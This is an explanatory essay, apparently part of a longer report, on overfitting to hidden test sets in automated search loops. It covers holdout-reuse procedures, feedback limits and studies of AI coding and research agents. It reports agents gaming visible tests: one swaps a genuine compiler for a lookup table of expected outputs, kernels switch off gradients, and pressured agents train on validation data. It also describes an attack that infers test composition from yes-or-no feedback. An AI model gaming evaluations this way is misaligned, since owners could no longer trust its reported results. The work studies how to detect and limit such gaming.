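Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst consult a holdout set many times. The analyst can use the training set freely, but only the procedure can read the holdout set. Before the work starts, the owner chooses a threshold (0.04 in the experiment), an amount of random noise, and a budget for the number of disagreements the procedure may report. For each candidate, the procedure then does the following:

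1. It computes the candidate's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the difference between the two with the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training score.
4. If the difference is above it, the procedure returns the holdout score with some noise added, deducts one from the budget, and draws new noise for the threshold.
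5. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

When a candidate does about equally well on both sets, Thresholdout returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree. When they disagree, the noise keeps any single holdout example from having much effect on the answer. In the experiment on data with no signal, Thresholdout reported the classifier's accuracy correctly to within about the threshold. When the data included 20 features with a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

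The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number of reported disagreements can grow only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this as a limit of the method. The constants are a bigger obstacle in practice. For 100 candidates, ten reported disagreements, an error of at most 0.05 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 55 million holdout examples. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings than the proof requires, and they say the proof's values are not meant for direct use.

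A search loop could use this procedure with the visible score in place of the training score, since the proof holds for any initial guess. The agent would then receive feedback from the hidden tests only when its gain on the visible tests had failed to transfer to them.

### The Ladder

The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, needs no training score. They designed it for contest leaderboards, which only have to show the best result so far. The owner chooses a step size, such as 0.01, and the procedure works with a loss, so lower is better:

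1. It starts with no best loss, so the first candidate always counts as an improvement.
2. It computes each new candidate's loss on the hidden data.
3. If that loss beats the best so far by more than the step size, the procedure rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step, reports it and stores it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, it repeats the old best loss.

A candidate that is slightly better therefore gets the same feedback as one that is much worse. This defeats the voting attack, which depends on telling slightly lucky guesses from slightly unlucky ones. With a step of 0.01 and a loss between 0 and 1, the Ladder can report only about 100 improvements, however many candidates the agent submits.

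The guarantee is still loose. With 10,000 hidden examples, 100 candidates and a step of 0.05, the proof allows an error of about 0.15. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically from the chance variation between two candidates' results. This is a simple form of the statistical tests used for accepting a change. In their simulated attack on 4,000 labels, this version showed only a small bias, while the error of an ordinary leaderboard grew quickly with the number of submissions.

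They then ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows only that the Ladder did no harm there. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder has a weakness on small datasets that leads to severe overfitting of the leaderboard.

Like the Ladder, Autoresearch keeps only improvements, but it lacks the Ladder's protection. Its agent receives the exact score of every experiment, including those it discards, and Autoresearch sets no minimum size for an improvement.

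### A limit set by the amount of feedback

Both procedures work by restricting what the answers reveal. Gallego gives a formula for how misleading a score can be after a given total amount of feedback:

r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) ÷ (2N))

- r is the margin of error. With a probability of at least 1 − β, no candidate's true average score is more than r below its measured score.
- B is the range of possible scores on a single test, from the lowest to the highest.
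- k is the total feedback in bits. A yes-or-no answer is one bit, and a number in the usual computer format is 64.
- β is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, so β = 0.05 means 95% confidence.
- N is the number of tests, which must be independent random draws from the population that the claim covers.

The proof reduces the adaptive search to a fixed list of possible candidates. If the agent makes its random choices in advance, its first candidate is fixed. Its second depends only on the first answer, so if each answer is yes or no, there are two possibilities. Its third depends on two answers, so there are four. The full list, including the starting program, has at most 2^(k+1) candidates.

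Someone could in principle list all of these candidates before drawing the tests, so the argument for a fixed list applies. By Hoeffding's inequality, each candidate's measured score exceeds its true score by more than r with probability at most exp(−2Nr²/B²). Multiplying this bound by 2^(k+1), setting the result to β and solving for r gives the formula.

For a loop with ten rounds, one yes-or-no answer per round, three test settings and 95% confidence, the sum (k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β) is 11 × 0.693 + 3.00 = 10.62. Dividing by 2N = 6 and taking the square root gives a margin of r ≈ 1.33B, which is uninformative because it is wider than the whole range of possible scores. Reducing the margin to 0.1B requires 10.62 ÷ 0.02, or about 530 settings.

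The table applies the same formula to other kinds of feedback.

| Feedback during the search | Total bits (k) | Tests needed for a margin of 0.1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | about 180 |
| 10 yes-or-no answers | 10 | about 530 |
| 100 yes-or-no answers | 100 | about 3,700 |
| 100 scores rounded to a whole percent | about 670 | about 23,000 |
| 10 rounds with three exact speeds each | 1,920 | about 67,000 |
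| 100 exact scores | 6,400 | about 222,000 |

The row with 1,920 bits matches the speeds reported in ten rounds of Gallego's kernel experiments, which used three visible settings. Feedback is only part of the problem in those experiments. With no feedback at all, the margin would still be 0.78B, because three numbers are too few to support a general claim about speed, even for a program written by someone who never saw a score.

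The formula counts all the information the answers could have revealed, and most agents use much less. A gain can therefore be real even when the guarantee is useless, and most of the winning kernels in those experiments did transfer. Because the three settings were chosen by hand, the formula illustrates the problem there but does not strictly apply.

The total k must count everything that influenced the search, including answers from earlier runs if the agent or its owner applied lessons from them. An engineer who checks a hidden test every evening uses up at least one bit each time.

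### An attack that needs only yes-or-no answers

Gallego also proves that the formula cannot be improved much without further assumptions. The proof uses an attack that raises a program's measured score without changing its true score. The attack assumes that a program can recognise which of several equally common groups a test belongs to, and can do better or worse on each group by a fixed amount, σ.

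Suppose the pool has 48 tests from 12 groups. Each group should supply about four tests, but by chance some will supply more. The attacker pairs up the groups and, for each of the six pairs, submits a program that does better than a plain reference version on the first group and worse on the second. The evaluator reports only whether the program scores higher than the reference. If it does, the first group has more tests in the pool than the second.

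If one pair has six tests from the first group and two from the second, the program's average score rises by σ × (6 − 2) ÷ 48, or σ/12. After six questions, the attacker knows which group is more common in each pair and combines the six choices in one final program. On new tests, the groups are equally common, so the gains and losses cancel exactly.

With m groups, the measured score rises on average by at least (σ/8)√(m/N). For 48 tests, 12 groups and the largest σ that the assumption allows, this minimum is about 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. In Gallego's simulation, the inflation was about 14 points. The attack uses k = m/2 bits of feedback, so the inflation grows as √(k/N), the same rate as the upper bound.

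The assumption is realistic for kernels, since several winners in the kernel experiments ran different code for different settings. The models that wrote them did not need the attack's carefully chosen queries, because the feedback included the speed at each setting.

Drawing hidden sizes at random from a wide range also limits this attack. In one of Gallego's examples, the pool has 2,048 tests drawn from about 100,000 possible sizes, and a program has special code for up to 128 of those sizes. This can inflate its score by at most 0.018σ on average. But a program can also branch on ranges, such as all sizes above 50,000, and it is easy to choose ranges that are equally common. In a simulation with 25,600 possible settings, an attack using ranges inflated the score nearly 50 times as much as one using individual values.

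### Why reuse has often done little harm

Researchers have tuned image classifiers on the same few test sets for years, which should have caused severe overfitting if the worst case were typical. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether it had by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They followed the original methods as closely as they could, including the labellers' instructions.

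Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 lower for ImageNet. The most recent models lost the least, although they had benefited from the most tuning and should have lost the most if overfitting to the old test sets had caused the drop. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, whereas one of an older type fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The models also kept almost the same ranking. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

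Recht and colleagues think that the new images were slightly harder. When they built another version of the ImageNet test from the images that human workers had most often matched to the right category, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original. They acknowledge that reuse could still have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, which their method can't detect. The study is reassuring about whether one model is better than another, but it gives much less support to a claim that a model is 98.4% accurate.

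Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison because the two sets of test data should be equally hard. Kaggle normally splits the test data at random into a public part, which supplies scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, most of them with thousands of submissions. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the two scores usually differed by less than one percentage point, even among the top submissions.

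The exceptions mostly had unusual test data. One contest had a public test set of only 90 examples. Another had about 4,000 recordings, but they came from seven people, so the number of independent tests was closer to seven. In a third, the organisers had not split the data into two equivalent parts.

A one-point difference is small in a contest where accuracies range from 50% to 90%, but a search loop may keep changes that raise the score by only a tenth of a point. Roelofs and colleagues also found more large gaps than chance would explain in most of the contests they examined closely, and the top submissions had the most. Their test assumed that submissions were independent, which they weren't, so this is only weak evidence of overfitting.

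In a contest about detecting the Higgs boson, which had almost 2,000 participants, Luboš Motl's team behaved most like a search loop, adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. Eighth is still a strong result, so much of the team's progress was real, but anyone who chose the model with the highest public score would have missed the best one.

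Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reuse does so little harm. Researchers may unknowingly follow something like the Ladder by acting only on clear improvements, an explanation Blum and Hardt had also proposed. Or the models people train may be too similar for any of them to fit the quirks of one test set, since they come from standard training methods that cannot single out particular test images. The researchers could not determine which explanation was right.

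### Research agents with one-bit feedback

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested these ideas on AI agents in a loop modelled on autoresearch. An agent running on Claude Opus edited a training script, trained a model and received feedback from a validation set that it could not open. A separate holdout set played no part in the search.

The eight tasks covered much of ordinary machine learning. Five were classification tasks, on census records, synthetic gene data, film reviews, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The other three involved training a language model, an image generator, and a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer. Most of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and the language model's had five million tokens.

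With ordinary numerical scores, agents ran for up to several hundred rounds. Validation and holdout scores stayed close together on all eight tasks.

Bertran and colleagues then replaced the score with a single bit, which told the agent whether its latest model had beaten the best one so far. On all eight tasks, with three runs per task, agents given one-bit feedback matched or slightly exceeded the holdout performance of agents given numerical scores. The exact numbers apparently contributed very little, which makes sense if most useful changes, such as a different architecture, have effects large enough to show up in one-bit feedback.

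One-bit feedback also gives a usable guarantee. Bertran and colleagues set a limit of 50 submissions and seven improvements before each run. Fifty yes-or-no answers could produce about 10^15 different histories. But the first model always counts as an improvement, so the model chosen at the seventh improvement depends only on which six of the other 49 submissions were improvements, and there are about 14 million such combinations.

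For the five classification tasks, the resulting 95% margins ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Validation and holdout accuracy actually differed by 0 to 1.9 points. The guarantee holds only if the owner sets both limits before the search, rather than choosing them afterwards to make the margin look small.

### Can a short description reproduce the result?

The compression argument starts from the winning model. If a few words are enough to reproduce it, the model can contain little information about the validation set, because the number of short messages is limited and the models they describe form a fixed list.

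To test this, Bertran and colleagues had one agent read the records of the numerical-score runs and describe each new best strategy in at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then trained a model using only this description and the training data. It had no access to the validation data, code or history. One slightly longer description, for a model that judges film reviews, named a standard pretrained language model, a learning rate, a batch size and a few other settings. In 38 of 41 cases, the new model's validation result was no more than 5% worse than the original's. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and the other was on CIFAR-10.

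The 5% criterion is too lenient for some tasks. On the film reviews, agents with an empty description averaged 91.1% accuracy, while the best model in the one-bit runs reached 94.3%. The relative difference is about 3.5%, so an agent with an empty description would have passed. The same is true of the census task. The eight cases from these two tasks are therefore weak evidence that the descriptions conveyed the improvement.

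The language model provides better evidence. Its agent had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults, and performance held up when the description shrank from 64 tokens to 16. At eight tokens, performance dropped sharply because the description no longer included the batch size and two details of the architecture.

The descriptions give a weak mathematical guarantee, with a margin of about 20 percentage points for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32-token descriptions and 5,000 validation examples. The guarantee also covers only the reproduced model, not the original. The successful reproductions help explain why these agents didn't overfit, but the one-bit runs are a better basis for stating a margin.

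Both arguments assume that the agent knew nothing about the validation data beforehand. Several of the datasets are old and public, so Claude may have seen parts of them in training. The agents improved gradually over many rounds, which suggests they were not simply recalling the answers, but only newly collected data could rule out recall.

### What happened when agents had the validation data

In a further experiment, Bertran and colleagues tried to make the agents overfit by giving them the validation examples and labels and telling them that their "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximise validation performance. The agents then trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

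Fresh agents given compressed descriptions of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the validation result at each of the 38 checkpoints with these gains. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, so the check raises some false alarms. It can be used without knowing how the overfitting happened, but it requires training a new model each time.

The contrast with the earlier runs is large, but several things changed at once. On three tasks, only the prompt and the access changed. The other five also had a smaller validation set. For CIFAR-10, it shrank from 5,000 images to 200, and one in ten training and validation labels was wrong. The exploits all relied on reading the validation data, so they are cases of data leakage that a separate scoring service would have prevented.

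The experiments show that agents pursuing ordinary research do little harm with scores, and that agents under pressure will misuse data they can read. No group received the aggressive prompt and only a score, so the experiments don't show what an agent under pressure would do with scores alone. Misuse is plausible, because Peng and colleagues saw agents try to reconstruct hidden cases from returned scores.

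### Matching the feedback to the tests

The worst case is a real concern for a kernel loop that reports exact speeds on three visible settings and lets kernels read which setting they are running on. Its visible score shows only how fast the winning kernel is on those three settings, so any wider claim needs other evidence. A prediction loop with 20,000 independent validation rows is much safer if the agent learns only whether each model improved and every candidate is an ordinary training recipe. Such a recipe sees only the training data, so it can't treat particular validation rows differently.

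N is the number of independent tests rather than the number of rows, so for a claim about new patients it is closer to the number of patients. If a kernel test uses millions of random numbers but only three array sizes, N is three for a claim about sizes.

The size of the gain matters too. With 20,000 rows and 100 yes-or-no answers, the formula gives a margin of about 4 percentage points. That is small enough to support a gain of ten points but too large to confirm a gain of half a point, even though the evidence from Kaggle suggests that most of the smaller gain could well be real.

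Withholding all detail would make many searches much slower. An agent whose kernel fails to compile needs the error message, and one tuning for speed benefits from knowing which setting is slow. The one-bit experiments covered only model training, so they don't show that kernel agents could do without detailed feedback. A reasonable compromise is to give full feedback on the visible tests and very little on a separate hidden pool.

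Dwork and colleagues describe a procedure, SparseValidate, that suits such a pool. It answers each check with a single bit and stops after a fixed number of failures. An owner could use it to raise an alarm whenever a candidate's hidden score falls well short of its visible score. With 100 checks and at most three alarms, there are about 167,000 possible sequences of answers, compared with about 10^30 if alarms are unlimited. By the same counting argument, a pool of about 750 independent tests would keep the error in the winner's hidden score within 0.1B, while unlimited alarms would require about five times as many tests.

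## Deciding how long to search

Limiting feedback makes a visible gain more trustworthy, but it doesn't determine when to stop searching. In a loop that keeps only improvements, another round can never lower the visible score of the current best version, so that score never gives a reason to return to an earlier one. Whether the extra rounds were worth running depends on the hidden score, which may rise, stay flat or fall during them.

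### Visible gains without hidden gains

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, measured how often the two scores diverge over 100 steps of search. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint the full paper in *SpecBench*. They work at Weco AI, which builds agents of this kind.

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 worked on 43 kernel tasks from KernelBench and ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming contests on scheduling, packing and similar puzzles. For kernel tasks, the agent saw how fast the kernel ran on its own. The researchers then measured how fast a complete model trained with that kernel. For contest problems, the agent saw its score on a limited set of test cases, and the hidden score came from the full set. Each model attempted each task three times in five configurations, one with an ordinary loop and four with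 some form of self-critique.

The paper counts an optimisation as reward hacking if it improves the visible score but not the hidden one, or fails the hidden test altogether. Across all five configurations combined, this happened in 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the contest ones. With the ordinary loop alone, the rates were 78.5% and 44.1%.

Some of these kernels were useless in training, for example because they switched off gradient calculation, which training needs. Others may have been sound but too minor to matter. If a kernel takes 1% of training time, doubling its speed saves half a percent, which timing noise can easily hide. The rule has no margin for this, so a hidden result of 0.999× counts as hacking and 1.001× does not. Neither kind of kernel helps someone who only wants faster training, but only the first kind is a sign of a bad search.

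The models' ranking by rate also depends on the task. With the ordinary loop, GPT-5.1 Codex had the lowest rate on kernels (70.5%) and the highest on contest problems (55.7%), while Opus had the highest on kernels (84.0%) and the lowest on contest problems (33.3%).

### What grew from 26.4% to 57.8%

According to the abstract, the "percentage of reward hacking" on the kernel tasks rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The results section describes the same two numbers as the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a hidden gain. That gap can differ from the percentage of tasks with a visible gain but no hidden one. Suppose 80 of 100 kernels are faster on their own (a visible gain), 30 are faster in training (a hidden gain), and 25 are both. The gap is 50 points, but 55 kernels have a visible gain without a hidden one.

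The results section is probably right, since a gap can be smaller than the 73.8% hacking rate on the same tasks. The paper doesn't reconcile the figures.

On either reading, the growth does not prove that later steps made the kernels worse. A kernel with no visible gain after 10 steps can't yet count as a false gain. Take some invented counts that fit the published gaps. If 40 of 100 kernels had a visible gain after 10 steps and 14 had a hidden gain, the gap would be 26 points. If those counts rose to 90 and 32 after 100 steps, the gap would be 58 points, even though real improvements had more than doubled. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the legitimate gains and the later ones mostly find exploits. That may be true, but showing it would require the hidden scores themselves.

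In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap between visible and hidden test results on 30 larger programming tasks, such as writing a database or a compiler. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. The typical gap never closed as the search went on, and the largest gaps often grew.

A long search can replace a genuine solution with one that exploits the visible tests. In one run on the C compiler task, the agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that looked up the expected outputs in a 2,900-line table. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it. An owner who had kept the earlier version could have gone back to it.

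### Asking the model to check itself

The workshop paper also tested a remedy called retrospection. At certain points the model reviews the search history, including code changes and scores, and judges whether it is exploiting the test. If the answer is yes, the loop adds a warning to later prompts. The evaluator stays the same, so an exploit that is already the incumbent remains the incumbent until something scores higher.

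| When the model reviews the search | Hacking rate, kernels | Hacking rate, contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a step, with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a step, with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a step, with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two of the variants lowered the rate on kernels. Reviewing with a probability of 15% lowered it by 17 points, but this may well be chance, since there is no obvious reason why a review should help at 15% and not at 10% or 20%. Reviewing each new best score lowered it by 19 points, which makes more sense because that is when an exploit would enter the incumbent. However, this variant also raised the rate on contest problems by almost 21 points. An owner who wants to use self-critique would have to test it on their own tasks, with hidden scores,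 and can't use it as a reason to search longer.

### Flat stretches and late tuning

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected 121 runs of 100 iterations each. The runs used four frameworks (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX) on six mathematical tasks and the ten ALE-Bench problems.

Runs typically follow a pattern called "jackpot-then-flat". In the median contest run, the best visible score came about halfway through, and later iterations never beat it. But it is only clear in hindsight that a run has reached its best score. Half the mathematical runs found their best program in the last quarter, so stopping every run at iteration 75 would have missed those improvements.

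Repeated code is another possible sign that a search is producing fewer new ideas. About 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew over the run in 118 of 121 cases. Some growth is inevitable, however, because the stock of deleted lines that a new line can match keeps getting larger. Repetition therefore justifies inspecting a run but is weak grounds for ending it.

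A plateau can also be a reason to change the search. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks and found no significant link between computing cost and final performance. A seventh agent, which explored more broadly whenever progress stalled, beat all six. Its designers took the idea from the results of the other six, so it still needs to be tested on new tasks.

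On mathematical tasks, ordinary tuning of a program's constants can replace many of the late rounds. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a language model choose up to eight constants in each, such as a step size or the number of restarts, and a sensible range for each constant. A standard optimiser then tried 24 combinations of values without changing anything else. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final best program from the same run, and 13 matched or beat it.

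The largest gain was on the problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The full search ended at 0.521, while the tuned mid-run program reached 0.886. Fifteen comparisons are not many, but tuning takes only 24 evaluations, so an owner can try it before running another 50 rounds. In these tasks the visible test is the whole task, so tuning to it does no harm. Tuning a kernel or a prediction model this way fits it more closely to the visible tests, so the result needs the same hidden check as any other candidate.

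### Re-scoring the contest programs

For the contest problems, Pelleriti and colleagues also scored 30 runs on the private test cases that the contest site AtCoder uses for judging. They compared each run's starting program with its final one. In 9 runs, both the visible and the private result improved. In another 9, the visible score rose and the private result fell. In the other 12, the private result did not change.

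According to the text, two of the four frameworks overfit on at least 30% of their problems, but the accompanying counts show three: EvoX (3 of 8), OpenEvolve (3 of 9) and ShinkaEvolve (2 of 6). GEPA overfit on 1 of 7. The counts also include losses of very different sizes. Three runs lost more than 200 points on AtCoder's rating scale, while two others lost a negligible 1 and 3 points.

The losses can be large, however. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 private rating points and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, although both had raised their visible scores. On another problem, ShinkaEvolve gained 30 points while the other three frameworks lost points, so an owner can't avoid losses by picking the right framework. The published comparison covers only the start and end of each run, so it doesn't show whether a shorter search would have prevented the losses.

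### Longer searches that paid off

Some long searches keep improving on hidden data. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's research agent on 30 Kaggle competitions. Tripling the computing time from 24 to 72 hours produced a small gain, raising the agent's average leaderboard position from the 81.5th percentile to the 83.1st. The researchers attribute the overfitting others had seen in long searches mainly to noisy evaluation. Bertran and colleagues also found that validation and holdout scores were close after up to several hundred rounds.

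In both of these studies, the hidden data resembled the data that guided the search. The kernel study instead tested each kernel in a different use, and the contest agents saw only a limited set of cases. Extra rounds are probably riskier when the visible tests are few or leave out something the user needs. Zhao and colleagues tested this idea directly, with mixed results. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9 but increased the gap on the C compiler by 25 points.

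*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of how to measure what later rounds gained. The researchers' loop, AIDE², rewrote a research agent's code for eight days, resulting in 100 versions, including the original. It accepted seven changes, the last at step 85. The researchers then tested three versions on four benchmarks not used in the search.

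| Benchmark and measure | Starting version | Step 47 | Step 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest performance | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 |
| MLE-Bench, leaderboard percentile as a fraction | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 |
| FML-bench, average improvement | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 |

By step 47, the agent had made most of its progress on all four benchmarks. The later steps brought a clear gain only on ALE-Bench, and the differences on the other three are within the margin of error. That gain was a good reason to run the second half of the search for an agent meant for contest-style algorithms, but not for one meant for Kaggle competitions, where stopping early would have saved money.

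### Why the failure rates are not comparable

The contest runs had 9 losses in 30, or 30%. Gallego found the same percentage of kernels failed to transfer, but the match is a coincidence because the two studies count different things. Srikanth and colleagues report another rate for kernels that an agent tuned in isolation and the researchers then put into model training. It fell from 55% with the starting version of their agent to 32% with the version from step 85.

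| Tasks | Visible gain required | Hidden result that counts as a failure | Search length | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels in model training, workshop paper | Above 1.0× | 1.0× or less, or a failed run | 100 steps | 73.8% of all optimisations |
| Metal kernels on a new setting | At least 1.05× | Below 1.05×, or wrong output | Mostly 10 to 15 rounds | 30% of wins |
| Contest programs on private cases | Any | Any loss | 100 iterations | 30% of re-scored runs |
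| Kernels in model training, AIDE² | Above 1.02× | Less than half the speedup survives, or a crash | 20 steps | 55%, falling to 32% |

A kernel with a visible speedup of 1.30× and a hidden speedup of 1.03× is a failure under Gallego's rule but not under the workshop paper's. If the visible speedup is 1.03× and the hidden one is 0.99×, the kernel counts as hacking under the workshop paper's rule, but Gallego excludes it because the visible gain is too small to be a win. Three of Gallego's 16 failures had hidden speedups of 1.01× or 1.02×, so they would not have counted under the workshop paper's rule. The failure rate also depends on the denominator, since Gallego's 16 failures are 30% of the 53 wins but 25% of the 65 completed runs.

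The baselines also differ. The workshop paper measures kernels against PyTorch, Gallego against a supplied starting kernel, and the contest study against each run's first program. It is easier to stay ahead of a slow baseline on a hidden test. We therefore can't treat the difference between 30% and 73.8% as the effect of searching for 100 rounds instead of 15. Measuring that effect would require the same tasks, the same rule and hidden scores at several points in the same runs.

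### A stopping procedure

An owner can collect those scores from a single run:

1. Before the search, set a maximum number of rounds or a budget, and put aside two separate sets of hidden tests.
2. During the search, save the starting program and every new incumbent, with its round number. Discarded candidates don't matter here, so a night of a hundred experiments may leave only 15 or 20 versions.
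3. After the search, score all the saved versions on the first hidden set. If the score is a running time, measure them all in one session.
4. Express each visible and hidden score relative to the starting program's, and plot both curves against the round number.

Gallego plotted such curves for three runs. The visible and hidden scores moved together until the incumbent kernel included code that suited only the visible settings. After that, the visible score kept rising, but either the hidden score fell below the starting kernel's or the kernel gave wrong results.

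The gap between visible and hidden speedups is a poor guide to when to stop. A version with a visible speedup of 2.0× and a hidden one of 1.5× is better than an earlier version with 1.1× on both, despite its larger gap. If the hidden speedup is still rising at the end, a longer search may help. If it has been flat since round 40, the owner can choose a version from about that point and run the next similar search for fewer rounds. If it drops sharply, the change made in that round is worth checking, although a single low score may only be noise.

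When each round takes hours, waiting until the search ends to check the hidden score can waste a lot of time. The owner can instead check it at ten planned points and stop at the first clear drop. If the agent learns nothing from these checks and they can only end the run, the search can end in at most eleven places, so the checks reveal little. This no longer holds if the owner goes back to an older version after a drop and continues from there, because the hidden score then affects the direction of the search.

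### When hidden scores become validation data

Once the owner uses the hidden curve to choose a version, the first hidden set has served as validation data. Suppose a search leaves 20 versions that are all truly 80% accurate, and the owner scores them on 500 hidden rows. If their errors were independent, the best version would typically score about 83%. Versions from one search usually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but the highest score still tends to be too high. The same bias arises if the owner used the curve only to choose where to stop.

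A large hidden set limits the damage because the 20 versions were fixed before anyone looked at the hidden scores. This protection ends if the search resumes after the owner has seen the curve.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues use separate data for each of these roles. Their agent trains models on 80% of the labelled examples. Another 10% supplies the scores that guide the search, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final program. They then measure the result on the competition's own test data. This split leaves a fifth less data for training, which can hurt on a small dataset. They also cite an earlier experiment in which choosing the final program by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that increase came from finding better programs and some from luck, and the same test scores can't be used to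 tell how much came from each.

Srikanth and colleagues needed a further test for the same reason. Their agents never saw the private scores on the selection tasks, but the loop used those scores to choose among 100 versions. They write that the scores "cannot by themselves establish generalization", so they added the four outside benchmarks. If they now picked the step-47 version because it did best on MLE-Bench, its 0.730 would no longer be a held-out result, and they would need new competitions to measure how well that version generalizes.

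## Choosing a winner when scores are noisy

The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, even if nothing has leaked and no candidate exploits the evaluator, because the top candidate usually got there partly by luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In a search loop, a lucky candidate may also score higher than a better one and be chosen instead.

### The best of 100 equal candidates

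Suppose a loop produces 100 candidates that all have a true accuracy of 50%, and scores each of them once on 30 questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one score, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) = 0.091, or about 9 points

The largest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of these candidates should therefore score about 50 + 2.5 × 9.1, or 73%, which looks like a 23-point gain over a typical candidate even though there is no real gain. Adding questions reduces this false gain much more than testing fewer candidates does. With 300 questions instead of 30, the best score falls to about 57%, while with 1,000 candidates instead of 100 it rises only to about 80%.

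Real candidates do differ. If their true qualities vary with a standard deviation of s, and each score has a standard error of e, then the part of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is

real share = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Suppose the true accuracies of the 100 candidates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points. On 30 questions, true differences account for 9 ÷ (9 + 83), or about 10%, of the variance in scores. The top scorer will typically score 24 points above average, but just over 2 of those points reflect higher true accuracy. The truly best candidate is about 7.5 points above average, so the loop has probably missed it. On 300 questions, true differences account for 52% of the variance, and the winner's true accuracy is typically 5.4 points above average.

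Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a version of this formula on loops in which Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions. The formula predicted well what share of the winner's lead over the other rewrites was real, with an average error of 0.06, or 0.03 when they replaced the bell curve with the actual spread of effects. With 16 test questions, that share ranged from 1% to 51%.

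Keeping only apparent improvements adds to the bias if most changes do harm. A change that makes a program worse by one standard error will still score higher than the incumbent about 16% of the time, and when it does, it will look better by half a standard error on average. A loop could accept a series of such changes, each tested on new questions, and record an improvement at every step while the program got worse. Harmful changes are common in practice. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites in Hu and Tang's detailed runs were real improvements.

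In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on 16 reused questions than on 600 held-out ones. With 256 reused questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. When there is little left to improve, the logged gain can be entirely false. Hu and Tang also ran the loops on a newer Qwen model, starting from an instruction that was already good. With 16 questions, the loops logged gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and stayed the same on the other.

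### Scaffolds that lost to a majority vote

A scaffold is a program that solves a problem through a series of calls to a language model, for example by asking for several answers and then checking them. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared three ways of searching for scaffolds that answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Two were evolutionary systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve. In the third, random sampling, a model wrote 50 scaffolds independently and the researchers kept the one with the best score.

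AIME has 30 questions a year. Each scaffold answered the 2024 questions three times, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano, so its score came from 90 answers. The winning scaffold from each of the three methods then answered the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for all three, and all three did worse than a plain majority vote, which asks the model each question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

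The 2025 questions were probably harder, since the majority vote also lost about 5%. But when Gideoni and colleagues reran the winning scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions used in the search, accuracy was lower than during the search. Question difficulty can't explain that drop, so the scaffolds had won partly because the model happened to answer well during the search's three evaluations.

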